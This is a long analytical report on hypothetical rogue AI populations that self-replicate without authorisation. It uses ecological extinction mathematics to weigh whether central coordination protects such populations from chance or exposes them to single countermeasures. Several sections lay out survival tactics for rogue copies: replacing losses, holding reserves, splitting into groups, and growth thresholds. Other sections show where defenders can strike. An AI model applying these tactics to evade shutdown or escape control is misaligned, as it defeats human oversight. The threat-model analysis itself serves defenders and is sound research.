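# Central coordination and the survival of rogue AI populations: protection from chance, exposure to single countermeasures

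## The question: many separate risks or one shared risk

A rogue AI population is a hypothetical set of AI systems that run, and can add more systems like themselves, without authorisation from any human. AI safety researchers worry about such populations because defenders would have to find and stop every member, whereas a lone unauthorised system can be dealt with in one place. How hard that would be depends partly on how the population is organised. The members might all follow one plan for sharing resources and replacing members that disappear, or each might operate independently. Following one plan seems to make the population sturdier, since lost members can be replaced, but it may also give defenders a single target instead of hundreds.

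### Two populations of 100

Imagine two populations of 100 systems each. In the first, every system has a 10% chance of failing in any given month, and the failures have nothing to do with one another: one system goes down when a hosting bill goes unpaid, another when an administrator notices odd traffic. In the second, all 100 systems stop if one particular server stops, and that server has a 10% chance of failing in any given month. (These figures, and everything worked out from them below, are illustrative arithmetic. Nobody has measured loss rates for a real rogue population.)

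Both populations lose an average of ten systems a month. The first would lose everything in a single month only if 100 unrelated failures coincided, and the chance of that is 0.1 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero. The second has a 10% chance of losing everything in any given month.

If no systems are replaced for a year, each has a 0.9^12, or 28%, chance of surviving, so the expected number of survivors is 28 in both cases. The table also includes an intermediate population, which has a 1% chance each month of losing every system at once. Its systems otherwise fail separately, at a rate that keeps each system's total monthly risk at 10%.

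| Population of 100 | Correlation between any two losses in a month | Expected survivors after a year | Chance that none survive the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses separate | 0 | 28 | about 4 in 10^15 |
| Mostly separate, with a 1% monthly chance of total loss | 0.09 | 28 | 11% |
| All depend on one server | 1 | 28 | 72% |

The intermediate population loses an average of ten systems a month, nine for unrelated reasons and one to the shared cause. Yet the shared cause accounts for almost all of its risk of dying out. Someone who watched this population for a few ordinary months would see only scattered failures and could easily conclude that it was safe.

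The correlation column measures what the rest of the discussion calls *correlated fate*, the tendency of systems to survive or fail together. For n systems that each fail with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between any two failures, the variance of the number lost is

$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

Monthly losses, which average ten, have a standard deviation of 3 when ρ is zero and 30 when ρ is one. Because ρ is multiplied by (n−1), even a correlation as small as 0.09 has a large effect in a population of 100.

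Adding more systems does not help against the shared cause. A second population of 200 systems, or 200,000, still has a 72% chance of being gone within the year. Replacing lost systems quickly does not help either if all of them are lost, because none remain to make replacements. Both measures work very well against separate losses.

### Terms

From here on, a *copy* means one active AI system that belongs to the population and can help add more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets a similar standard for self-replication. It requires the agent to deploy a complete, working replica on other machines without human supervision, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), the application code and the software environment in which both run. A file of weights on a disk does not count as a copy, but anyone or anything that runs it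 can start the population again, so a defender who has stopped every copy may still have work to do.

One copy of a model can run across many machines, so counting machines does not give the number of copies. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) describes an Anthropic demonstration in which fifteen cheap Android TV boxes together ran a single model, each holding two of its layers. That one copy was presumably fragile, since losing any box without a spare would break it.

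*Central coordination* means that one plan or one decision-maker directs many copies, including how tasks, resources and replacements are allocated. Agents can behave similarly without it. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a "fleet" of agents that a volunteer group called Swarmchasers found on Tencent's cloud platform. The agents were trying to get past a map service's anti-bot protections to learn which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents were coordinating in real time, and Tencent traced the activity to evaluations of other companies' models. The agents were not a rogue population in the sense used here, since they came from a test and Mint's account doesn't mention replication.

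Ecologists call the separate failures of the first imaginary population *demographic stochasticity*, meaning chance variation in which individuals survive and reproduce. *Density-Dependent Demographic Variation Determines Extinction Rate of Experimental Populations* includes in this term chance events that affect individuals independently. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer* compares the process to flipping a coin for each member of the population. The split between heads and tails is close to even over many flips but can be badly skewed over a handful.

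A *shared shock* changes the survival or replication of all copies at the same time. The ecological counterpart is environmental stochasticity, such as a run of dry years, along with the rare disasters that ecologists often list separately as catastrophes. In *Stochastic extinction*, Tremblay (2026) argues that catastrophes should not be listed separately, because they are only the far tail of ordinary environmental variation and nobody can say where the tail begins. His grouping is convenient here because a shock that removes a fifth of the copies affects them together, as does a more severe one that removes them all.

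A *common countermeasure* is a defensive action that works against every copy because all of them have the feature it targets. An example is a security update that closes a flaw on which every copy relies. Like a drought, it is a shared shock, but the ecological comparison is less apt here because a defender deliberately looks for weaknesses that all the copies share. A model that treats catastrophes as random weather may therefore underestimate their frequency for a population with an obvious common weakness. It may also overestimate their frequency if nobody has noticed the population yet.

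### What the copies may have in common

The single server in the example stood for the code, plans or command channel that a coordinated population may share. A defender exploits each in a different way.

Code here includes the weights and the program around them. Copies with the same code have the same flaws, so whatever defeats one is likely to defeat the rest, even if they have never communicated. Such a population is a *monoculture*, a term borrowed from farming.

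Plans are the rules that copies follow about where to run, what to do and when to replicate. Their weakness is that they make the copies predictable. A defender who works out from a few captured copies where the others will go can get there first, even if the copies' code varies.

The *command channel* is the communication route through which copies receive instructions or updates, or pool what they have learned. The effect of cutting it depends on what the copies can do alone. They will carry on if they need no further instructions, although they can no longer call for replacements or pass on a warning, but they will fail if they need new instructions every day.

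A population can share code, a plan or a communication channel without sharing the others. When Palisade Research had models replicate along a chain of test servers, each replica had the same weights and prompt but no link back to its source, so the replicas shared code and a plan but no channel. Copies of unrelated models could conceivably share a channel for receiving orders but no code. Calling a population "coordinated" therefore explains little about how it might die. Some shared dependencies also need no coordinator. Copies that never communicate may still rent from the same cloud provider, and they will all die if that provider shuts them out.

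### Where the question comes from

Conservation biologists were the first to study this problem, in animals and plants. Tremblay credits Shaffer (1981) with naming the different sources of randomness that threaten a small population, and Lande (1993) with describing them mathematically. The practical aim was to learn how large a population must be to have a good chance of surviving for a given time.

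Large size strongly protects a population against bad luck that strikes its members separately. According to *Integrating the underlying structure of stochasticity into community ecology*, the mean time to extinction under demographic stochasticity rises exponentially with carrying capacity, the number of individuals that the habitat can support. But Tremblay, citing Lande, says that environmental fluctuation can threaten even large populations. Tremblay also restates an older result of Feller's, that a population whose size stays steady on average will eventually die out by chance, and one that grows on average could still die out through a run of bad luck. A rogue population would be in most danger at the beginning, when it has only a few copies.

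Tremblay asks anyone who speaks of chance extinction to state the source of the randomness, the scale, the time horizon, and whether the claim concerns a process or an observed pattern. The first three apply directly to rogue AI populations. The claim that coordination makes such a population safer could hold for separate losses over a month but not for shared shocks over five years, or for the whole population but not for any particular group of copies within it. Tremblay also notes that a lineage is effectively lost once it can no longer replace itself, even while many adults remain alive. A few hundred AI systems that still run but cannot add new ones would be in that position, which matters for deciding when a defender has succeeded.

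In evolutionary biology, *evolutionary rescue* happens when a population adapts to a change that would otherwise have wiped it out. Its numbers fall at first, but some members happen to carry a trait that suits the new conditions, and their descendants multiply fast enough that the population recovers before it dies out. Both the population's starting size and its variety affect the chance of rescue.

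Variety among copies affects whether a population survives a countermeasure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a countermeasure stops any copy that lacks some protective feature, and that each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having it. If the copies vary independently, the chance that at least one survives is roughly 10% in a population of 100 and close to 100% in a population of 10,000. If the copies are identical, either all of them have the feature or none does, so the chance that any survive stays at 1 in 1,000 however many there are.

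AI copies might not depend on inherited variation the way beetles or bacteria do. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, point out that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself. A copy with that ability might find a way round a countermeasure and, if it had a channel to the other copies, share the solution with them. The channel would then help rescue the population. But some copy would have to stay active long enough to find the solution, and a fast enough countermeasure would prevent that.

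The AI side of the question has a shorter history. Safety researchers first wrote about "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning a model that deploys and spreads itself without human control. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, set out the rogue replication threat model. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. OpenAI had a related concept called model autonomy, and Google DeepMind had one called self-proliferation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) discusses these alongside METR's earlier work and identifies resource acquisition, self-replication and self-improvement among the key capabilities they cover.

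*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that draws on METR, adds that copies which evade detection better or earn money more efficiently would outcompete the rest. This selection requires differences among copies, so it would have very little effect in a population held strictly to one design.

One fairly narrow claim about rogue AI was that agents of roughly human ability would be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. Someone could believe this and still doubt that the agents would gain much computing power, do major damage, or deserve a high place among the risks that researchers work on. The argument for the claim was that agents running as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough labour to devise its own security, might be as hard to root out as insurgencies and hacker networks have been. This favours independence, but it also means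 that every cell has to work on problems that a coordinated population could solve once.

Early tests gave little reason for urgency. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a test suite called RepliBench to test separate skills involved in replication, such as obtaining computing power and keeping access to it. None of the seven leading models tested could manage every component, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model that passed them all might still fail to replicate from end to end.

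By late 2026 researchers at Palisade and Anthropic, among others, had shown end-to-end replication in test networks with deliberately weak defences. Outside the laboratory, AI agents have broken into systems and out of their own confinement, as in the 2026 attack on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. But on 9 October Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still classed full escape as hypothetical, and at the end of that month Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, still treated self-replicating models as a future development. Nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining rogue population in the wild.

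### Three positions

Hardly anyone has argued about coordination and survival in exactly these terms, so the positions below combine ideas from ecology, computer security and AI safety.

One view holds that coordination protects a rogue population, because a directed population can replace copies lost by chance and spread the rest so that no run of bad luck wipes it out. Another holds that coordination endangers the population, because central direction makes every copy depend on something that a single countermeasure can hit. A third view is that coordination itself matters fairly little, and that survival depends on which code, plans and channels the copies share and whether the survivors of an attack can manage without them.

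## The case that coordination protects a population from chance

A rogue AI population can die out by chance if its first few copies all fail before any of them replicates. Early survival may depend less on luck if the copies follow a single plan for when to replicate and how to use their resources.

### How a growing population dies out

A *branching process* is a model in which each individual independently leaves a random number of successors. *Extinction in a branching process* (2012) sets out the standard way to find the chance that such a population eventually dies out. Call a copy and all its descendants a line, and let x be the probability that one copy's line dies out. That happens if the copy leaves no successors, or if it leaves one and that successor's line dies out, or if it leaves two and both of their lines die out, and so on. Writing $p_k$ for the probability of leaving k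 successors gives

$$x = p_0 + p_1x + p_2x^2 + \dots$$

The extinction probability is the smallest x between 0 and 1 that satisfies this equation.

In a *birth-death process*, each copy adds others one at a time at an average rate b and fails at an average rate d. The next thing to happen to a copy is therefore an addition with probability b/(b+d) or a failure with probability d/(b+d). After an addition there are two copies, and the chance that both of their lines die out is x². So

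$$x=\frac{d}{b+d}+\frac{b}{b+d}\,x^2,$$

which has the solutions x = 1 and x = d/b. If b is larger than d, the smaller solution is d/b, the same ratio that *Bet-hedging against demographic fluctuations* (2017) gives for a population founded by one individual. If there are n founders whose fortunes are independent, all n lines have to die out:

$$P(\text{extinction})=\left(\frac{d}{b}\right)^n.$$

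*Fixation Probability for Competing Selective Sweeps* (Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson, 2008) gives an exact formula for the probability of extinction by any given date, and that probability approaches this value as time passes.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 1.2 a month and d is 1.0. The average copy then lasts a month and adds 1.2 others, so the population grows on average. A population with one founder still has an 83% chance of dying out. With 10 founders the chance is 16%, and with 20 it is 2.6%.

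Most of the danger comes early. Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin, in *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes*, give the probability that one founder's line has died out by time t, which in the present notation is

$$P_0(t)=\frac{d\,(e^{(b-d)t}-1)}{b\,e^{(b-d)t}-d}.$$

With the same rates, the chance that a line has died out is 48% after one month and 82% after a year, against an eventual 83%. A line that lasts a year is usually safe because it has grown. Surviving lines average about 61 copies after a year. The average across all lines is 11, which is misleading because most of them have no copies left.

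Extra founders help even more when replication is reliable. In a model of growing cell populations, *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* (2023) puts the extinction probability at 3.2% for a population that starts with one cell and about one in a million for one that starts with four. Like the formula above, this estimate assumes that no single event can remove all the founders.

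### What a coordinator can change

A coordinator could help by raising b or lowering d, for instance by choosing more reliable machines. Protection from chance is a narrower benefit that would remain even if the average rates stayed the same. It comes from reducing the variance in how many successors the copies leave.

Divide time into periods, and count as a copy's successors every copy that it leaves at the end of a period, including itself if it is still running. Let the average number be 1 + s, so that s is the growth margin, and let V be the variance. When s is small, expanding the equation for x near x = 1 gives an approximate equation for φ = 1 − x, the probability that one line survives:

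$$\varphi \approx (1+s)\varphi-\frac{V}{2}\varphi^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varphi\approx\frac{2s}{V}.$$

*Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (2020) states this result for populations that only just grow. The chance that n independent lines all fail is (1 − φ)^n, the expression that *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2015) also uses, and for small φ this is close to

$$P(\text{extinction})\approx e^{-2sn/V}.$$

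*The fixation probability and time for a doubly beneficial mutant* (2016) obtains the same exponential for a continuous model with a variance of one.

A population of 10 copies with a growth margin of 0.1 has about a 37% chance of extinction if the variance, V, is 2. If a coordinator cuts V to 0.5 without changing the margin, the chance falls to about 2%. An exact calculation gives 1.9% for copies that leave no successors 20.5% of the time, one 49% of the time and two 30.5% of the time, so the approximation is good enough here. Because n and V appear in the formula only as a ratio, cutting the variance to a quarter protects the population as much as starting with four times as many copies.

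The most direct way to cut the variance is to replace lost copies deliberately. Copies that replicate at random may add nothing in a month when three of them fail. A coordinator that counts the survivors can order extra replacements that month and fewer in a good month. Because one copy's failure then prompts an addition elsewhere, the copies' outcomes are negatively correlated, and the total varies less than it would if they were independent. (V in the formula then stands for the variance of the total divided by n.) This works only if the population has spare capacity to replicate on demand.

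Pooling resources is of limited use if coordination only redistributes income from lucky copies to unlucky ones, as it may. Suppose each copy has a 55% chance each month of earning enough to run two copies the next month, and a 45% chance of earning nothing. A population that starts with 10 copies then has a (0.45/0.55)^10, or 13%, chance of eventually going extinct. Dividing the income equally would not change this, since the same total pays for the same number of copies.

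A reserve does help, because it carries income over from good months to bad ones. If the same population also starts with enough savings to run 10 copies for a month, the chance of extinction falls to (0.45/0.55)^20, or 1.8%. Saving one copy's running costs for a month protects against this sort of bad luck as much as running another copy does, although the savings earn nothing and so slow growth.

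Ten copies that each saved a month's costs would get the same protection without a coordinator. Pooling adds protection when separate holdings would go to waste. Two copies that each have half of one copy's costs for next month can combine their money to keep one running, and pooled money remains available if the copy that earned it is lost. However, every copy then relies on whatever holds the money.

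The benefit of lower variance shrinks quickly as the population grows. The table shows the approximation for different starting sizes, with s held at 0.1.

| Copies at the start | Chance of extinction, V = 2 | Chance of extinction, V = 0.5 | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61% | 14% | 47 |
| 10 | 37% | 2% | 35 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.03% | 13 |
| 50 | 0.7% | effectively 0 | 0.7 |
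| 100 | 0.005% | effectively 0 | 0.005 |

Biologists reached a similar conclusion about *bet-hedging*, a strategy that accepts lower average success in exchange for less variation. Starrfelt and Kokko's *Bet-hedging* (2012) describes a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or in separate nests, when each nest has an even chance of flooding. She expects one surviving offspring either way, but the chance of having none is 50% with one nest and 25% with two. In a large, well-mixed population, this difference hardly affects the strategy's success, because the results average out over many mothers. If building a second nest even slightly reduced the expected number of surviving offspring, one nest would then be the better choice.

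The same reasoning suggests that coordination against chance is worthwhile mainly at the start, when the population is small. If it used up half the growth margin, 10 copies with V at 0.5 would still have only a 14% chance of extinction, compared with 37% for 10 uncoordinated copies with V at 2 and the full margin. A hundred copies would give up half their growth to remove a risk of 1 in 20,000. If copies fail to replace themselves on average, the population will die out anyway, and lower variance only makes its extinction more predictable.

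### Crawley and Tanaka's population threshold

The calculations so far hold the growth margin fixed. But copies that work together might also get better at adding copies, in which case coordination would matter to a large population too. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, October 2026) models this for populations of misaligned agents that gain computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents.

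In the model, a member is an active AI system that can help add others later, roughly what this discussion calls a copy. A controller and its subagents are one member if they act as one system, so a population under tight enough central control could in principle be a single member. In each period of average length τ, the population loses an expected fraction μ of its N members, and members try to add others.

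If members work independently, each attempt succeeds with probability q and adds κ members on average. The expected change is

$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt}=N(\kappa q-\mu).$$

The population grows if q exceeds μ/κ and shrinks if q is below μ/κ. Its size, N, doesn't affect which happens, because doubling N doubles both the additions and the losses.

If all members instead collaborate on one joint attempt per period, the attempt succeeds with a probability p(N) that can rise with N. Success adds κN members on average, for example because one discovery opens the way for every member to set up others in parallel. The equation becomes

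$$\tau\frac{dN}{dt}=N\,[\kappa p(N)-\mu],$$

so growth now requires p(N) to exceed μ/κ. A population that is too small to reach that success rate might reach it merely by being larger.

To find how p depends on N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. They assume that each small increase in the depth of the search solves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail. They also assume that the work needed grows exponentially with depth, and that the useful work a population does is proportional to its size. Together these give

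$$p(N)=1-(1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate measured in a test population of size $N_{\text{ref}}$. The exponent β, which they call the collaboration gain, determines how quickly failures become rarer as the population grows. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the *critical population size*:

$$N_{\text{crit}}=N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

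The population declines below this size and grows above it, a pattern ecologists call a strong Allee effect. The effect is named after Warder Allee, who with Edith Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. The formula requires κ to be larger than μ, since otherwise even certain success would not make up for the losses.

In the worked example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds a 10% success rate, but growth needs 20%. The laboratory would see a population that cannot sustain itself. With β at 0.035, however, the formula puts the threshold at about 463 agents. The gain is so small that the population has to grow to 29 times the tested size to double its success rate.

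In this example, the population would grow slowly just above the threshold. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, the expected growth rate is about 0.2% a period at 500 agents and 8% at 10,000. At 400 agents, the population shrinks by about 0.4% a period. Each loss then makes the next joint attempt slightly less likely to succeed, which would not happen with independent copies.

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that a safety test on a few agents cannot rule out growth in a larger group. They recommend that laboratories enlarge agent populations gradually, in controlled settings, and re-estimate the threshold for each generation of models.

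### Which assumptions rest on data

The assumed shape of p(N) has some indirect support. Under the formula, success rises with the logarithm of N near the tested size, and Crawley and Tanaka cite three results with a similar pattern. The UK's AISI found that agents completed more steps of a cyberattack exercise when they used more computation. OpenAI reported the same kind of gain on open mathematics problems, and Zhan and colleagues found it in software reproduction tasks with up to 1,024 agents. Agents did not add members to their own population in any of these studies.

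There is little evidence on the size of β. OpenAI published results for its GPT-5.6 Sol model with 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to these results at five settings of reasoning effort and found values between 0.025 and 0.069. Each fit uses only three points, and OpenAI gave neither trial counts nor error margins. Crawley and Tanaka therefore call the fits a consistency check and warn against extrapolating from them.

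Extrapolation would be risky because the threshold depends heavily on β. If the rest of their example is unchanged, the highest fitted value of β gives a threshold of about 88 agents and the lowest gives about 1,800. These figures are this report's own calculations using their formula. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but published cyber results of this kind go up to only 16 agents.

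Useful work may also not be proportional to population size, because agents may repeat one another's work or wait for a controller to process their reports. If useful work grows with the 0.72 power of N, the threshold in the example becomes 1,714 agents. If a bottleneck makes useful work level off, then with the scale that Crawley and Tanaka chose for illustration, the threshold becomes 550, but no population grows at any size when β is below about 0.026. If congestion makes very large groups less productive than medium ones, the population grows only between 761 and 2,610 agents. A central controller is an obvious candidate for the bottleneck, so the arrangement that lets copies combine their work could also limit how much they gain from it.

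No measurements support the values of κ and μ, and the example specifies only their ratio, 0.20. No one knows whether a successful attempt would add members in proportion to N, or how soon machines and credentials would run short. The model leaves out these shortages, which is reasonable for finding where growth begins but not for predicting how large the population would become.

The constant loss rate is the most important assumption for the question of coordination. It is plausible for copies that run out of paid computing time one by one. It is less plausible for detection, since a larger population probably attracts more attention. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with N as an extension. In the example, if κ is 1 and defenders remove 25% of copies each period instead of 20%, the threshold rises from 463 to about 2,900.

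Even if μ rose with N, the equation would not account for whether losses happen together. It follows only averages, so it would give the same result for the two imaginary populations of 100 systems. The equation can therefore show how collaboration might create growth, but not that a collaborating population is safe.

### When every copy shares the same luck

Averages also don't show how much more results can vary when copies act jointly. With one joint attempt per period, every copy succeeds or fails together. When copies make separate attempts, some succeed while others fail, and in a large population the results average out.

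Suppose that κ is 1, μ is 0.2 and the joint attempt has a 25% chance of success. The required rate is 20%, so by Crawley and Tanaka's criterion the population grows. After a success it is 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8 times as large, and after a failure it is 0.8 times as large. The mean growth factor is

$$0.25\times1.8+0.75\times0.8=1.05.$$

But growth factors multiply from one period to the next, so what happens to a typical population depends on the average of their logarithms, the *expected log growth*:

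$$0.25\ln1.8+0.75\ln0.8\approx-0.02.$$

The typical population therefore shrinks by about 2% a period, even though the average population grows by 5%. If the success rate stayed at 25% for 100 periods, the average population would be about 130 times its starting size. The median population would be 13% of its starting size, and only a little over a quarter of populations would be larger than at the start. The average is high because a few populations succeed exceptionally often.

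Lewontin and Cohen (1969) showed in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* that a biological population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one.

Recalculating the threshold on this basis makes a large difference. With κ at 1 and μ at 0.2, expected log growth is zero when

$$p=\frac{-\ln0.8}{\ln1.8-\ln0.8}\approx0.275.$$

Replacing 0.20 with 0.275 in the critical-size formula raises the threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's example from 463 to about 7,800. The new figure is this report's own calculation, and it depends on the values of κ and μ as well as their ratio. Larger values mean the population risks more on each attempt.

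| κ | μ | Threshold by mean growth | Threshold by expected log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 463 | about 620 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 463 | about 1,900 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 463 | about 7,800 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 463 | about 163,000 |

So a population that makes many small joint attempts needs to be close to the original threshold in size, while one that makes a few large attempts may need to be enormous. Nobody knows which is more realistic. The new threshold is also less definite, since a population of 5,000 could pass it with one success and one of 9,000 could drop below it after one failure.

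Simulations confirm that shared luck can drive a population extinct even when expected log growth is positive. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) reports simulations of populations that started with 100 individuals, who averaged 0.76 offspring in bad generations and 1.16 in good ones. A third of generations were bad, and each bad generation affected the whole population. About a quarter of the populations died out within 100 generations. If each individual had faced its own sequence of good and bad conditions, the approximation used earlier would put the chance of extinction at roughly half a percent.

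They also found that negative expected log growth means a population will eventually die out, but does not determine how soon. Among populations with the same negative value, those with more variable growth were more likely to be alive after 100 generations. A rogue population with expected log growth of −0.02 might therefore last long enough to do considerable harm. The figure of 7,800 marks where the typical direction changes between growth and decline, but does not give the odds of survival to any particular date.

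### Many attempts under one plan

A defender of coordination can reply that a coordinator could divide the copies into groups and have each group try something different, instead of risking all the copies on one attempt.

Evolution offers a close parallel. Starrfelt and Kokko describe an imaginary plant in a climate where wet and dry years are equally likely. A plant specialized for wet years has an arithmetic mean success of 0.80, but its geometric mean, which reflects long-run growth, is only 0.775. Another plant has a single genotype that makes 44% of its seeds suited to dry years and the rest to wet ones, so its seeds do not all fail together. Its arithmetic mean is slightly lower, at 0.796, but its geometric mean is 0.795, so it displaces the specialist in the long run.

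Their general formula shows why this works. If m is the mean growth factor, σ² the variance in one individual's success, and ρ the correlation between individuals, the geometric mean is approximately

$$m-\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{2m}.$$

ρ equals one when the whole population makes a single joint attempt. Dividing the population into ten equal groups whose outcomes are independent reduces ρ to about a tenth, even though each copy's own prospects are as uncertain as before.

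In the earlier example, two groups with separate 25% chances would raise expected log growth from −0.02 to about +0.01. Ten groups would raise it to +0.04, close to the maximum of 0.049 that the mean growth factor allows.

However, smaller groups may be less likely to succeed if success depends on how many copies work together. The next table shows the threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's example for different numbers of groups, again with κ at 1 and μ at 0.2. The middle column assumes that each group benefits only from its own work. The last column assumes that groups share every discovery, so each attempt is as likely to succeed as if the whole population had worked on it, but that the attempts still succeed or fail independently. All figures are original calculations.

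| Separate attempts per period | Threshold if groups work alone | Threshold if groups share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 7,800 | about 7,800 |
| 2 | about 3,900 | about 1,950 |
| 3 | about 3,600 | about 1,200 |
| 10 | about 6,200 | about 620 |

In this example, groups that work alone do best when there are about three of them, because with more, each is too small to be effective. If the groups share discoveries, adding more of them keeps lowering the threshold towards the original 463. The reply therefore removes most of the objection under this more favourable assumption.

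This protection requires the coordinator to redistribute copies after each round. If two groups never exchanged copies and each staked everything on its own attempts at a 25% success rate, each would have an expected log growth of −0.02 and would tend to shrink. Moving copies from a successful group to an unsuccessful one lets the whole population benefit from whichever attempt worked.

Groups' luck would also average out without a coordinator if they followed a simple local rule of splitting in two whenever they became too large, with each half then making its own attempts. The advantage of a coordinator is that it can compare results across the whole population and stop groups from repeating the same mistake.

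That advantage is hard to combine with independent attempts. Groups that act on the same discovery will all fail if the discovery is wrong or if a defender closes the opening it revealed. The threshold of about 620 for ten groups depends on shared knowledge raising every group's chance of success without making their failures more correlated. If sharing made the groups all succeed or fail together, they would in effect be making one attempt, and the threshold would return to about 7,800.

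## The case that coordination exposes a population to one countermeasure

A coordinator can make separate losses almost harmless by replacing copies as they fail. It can't replace them if one event removes every copy, and the means it uses to direct the copies may make such an event more likely.

### The common-shock formula

Suppose that in each period a common countermeasure removes the whole population with probability c. If it doesn't, each of the n copies fails independently with probability q. The chance of losing everything in one period is then

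$$c+(1-c)\,q^n.$$

Let q be 0.2, n be 20 and c be 0.02 a month, and suppose a coordinator replaces all lost copies before the next month begins. The chance that all 20 copies fail separately in the same month is about 1 in 10^14, which is negligible. But the population still has a 1 − 0.98^24, or 38%, chance of extinction within 24 months because of the countermeasure. (These values are invented, and the calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

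| Copies maintained | Chance of extinction in 24 months, no common countermeasure | Chance of extinction in 24 months, c = 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 62% | 77% |
| 3 | 18% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 39% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 38% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 38% |

After the fifth copy, adding more copies barely changes the risk. Halving c would reduce the risk to 21%, which is lower than any number of extra copies could bring it.

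### How survival time grows with numbers

Ecologists have studied the same contrast for shocks that kill only part of a population. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, modelled a population that grows at a constant average rate up to a ceiling, K. He calculated how the mean time to extinction rises with K when only one source of randomness is present.

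How the mean time to extinction grows with K depends on the long-run growth rate, a continuous version of expected log growth. When this rate is positive, the time rises almost exponentially with K under demographic stochasticity, but only as a power of K under environmental stochasticity or random catastrophes. When it is negative, the time rises only with the logarithm of K, whatever the source of randomness.

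The table applies Lande's formulas to a population that grows by about 10% a month. The variance in individual success is 1, and the fluctuating environment adds a variance of 0.1 to the monthly growth rate. Catastrophes occur at a rate of 0.02 a month, and each removes 86% of the copies. The last column shows a case outside Lande's model, a countermeasure that arrives at the same rate and removes every copy.

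| Ceiling, K | Separate luck only | Fluctuating environment only | Catastrophes that remove 86% | Countermeasure that removes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 months | 134 months | about 220 months | 50 months |
| 100 | about 200 million months | about 1,900 months | about 1,300 months | 50 months |
| 1,000 | about 10^85 months | about 20,000 months | about 9,200 months | 50 months |

Bad luck that strikes members separately is the most urgent threat to a population with a ceiling of 10, but it hardly matters at a ceiling of 100, where the population's lifetime depends on shared shocks.

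In Lande's results, however, large numbers still give some protection against shared shocks, unless a shock leaves no survivors. He argued that earlier ecologists had been too pessimistic, and that even a population of modest size could last a long time if its long-run growth rate were well above zero. Each of his catastrophes leaves a fixed proportion alive. A population of 1,000 in the table would need four of them in quick succession to die out, because it regrows in between.

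The ceiling may also change. *Temporal variation may have diverse impacts on range limits* notes that a fluctuating carrying capacity greatly magnifies the risk from demographic stochasticity, even if the average capacity is large. If all the copies rented computing power from one company, that company could lower their ceiling at any time.

### Branching processes in a shared environment

The branching processes used earlier to calculate extinction treat each copy's luck as independent. Smith and Wilkinson (1969) removed that assumption in *On Branching Processes in Random Environments*. In their model, chance selects an environment for each generation, and the environment sets every living individual's odds of leaving no successors, one, two and so on. Individuals still reproduce independently once the environment is fixed. But as Keiding (1974) explains in *Extinction and Exponential Growth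 in Random Environments*, their fortunes are correlated because they share that environment.

Let m be the average number of successors per individual in a given environment. Smith and Wilkinson proved that extinction is certain if the expected value of ln m is zero or less. If it is above zero, the population has some chance of surviving for ever, provided that environments in which nearly everyone dies are not too common. *On Branching Processes with Random Environments* (Athreya and Karlin, 1971) generalised the model. Keiding's account of this work gives the same criterion for environments that are correlated over time, if their long-run pattern is stable. Correlation matters here because a defender who has succeeded once may be more likely to succeed again.

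The model also shows why starting with many copies gives less protection than it seems to. Let X be the chance that one founder's line dies out, given the whole sequence of environments it will face. With that sequence fixed, the lines of n founders are independent, so they all die out with probability X^n. Averaging over the possible sequences gives

$$P(\text{extinction})=E[X^n],$$

whereas founders with entirely separate luck would have an extinction probability of $(E[X])^n$.

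Suppose that half of possible futures are mild, with X at 0.2, and half are harsh, with X at 0.9. One founder's line then has a 55% chance of dying out. If ten founders each faced a separate future, the chance of losing all ten lines would be 0.55^10, or 0.25%. If they share one future, the chance is 17%, nearly all of it from the harsh case. When the expected value of ln m is zero or less, X is 1 in practically every future, and adding founders does not reduce the chance of extinction.

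The theorem doesn't cover a countermeasure that removes the whole population, because m is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. That case doesn't need a theorem, because if c stays above some fixed positive value, such a countermeasure will eventually occur, however fast the population grows beforehand.

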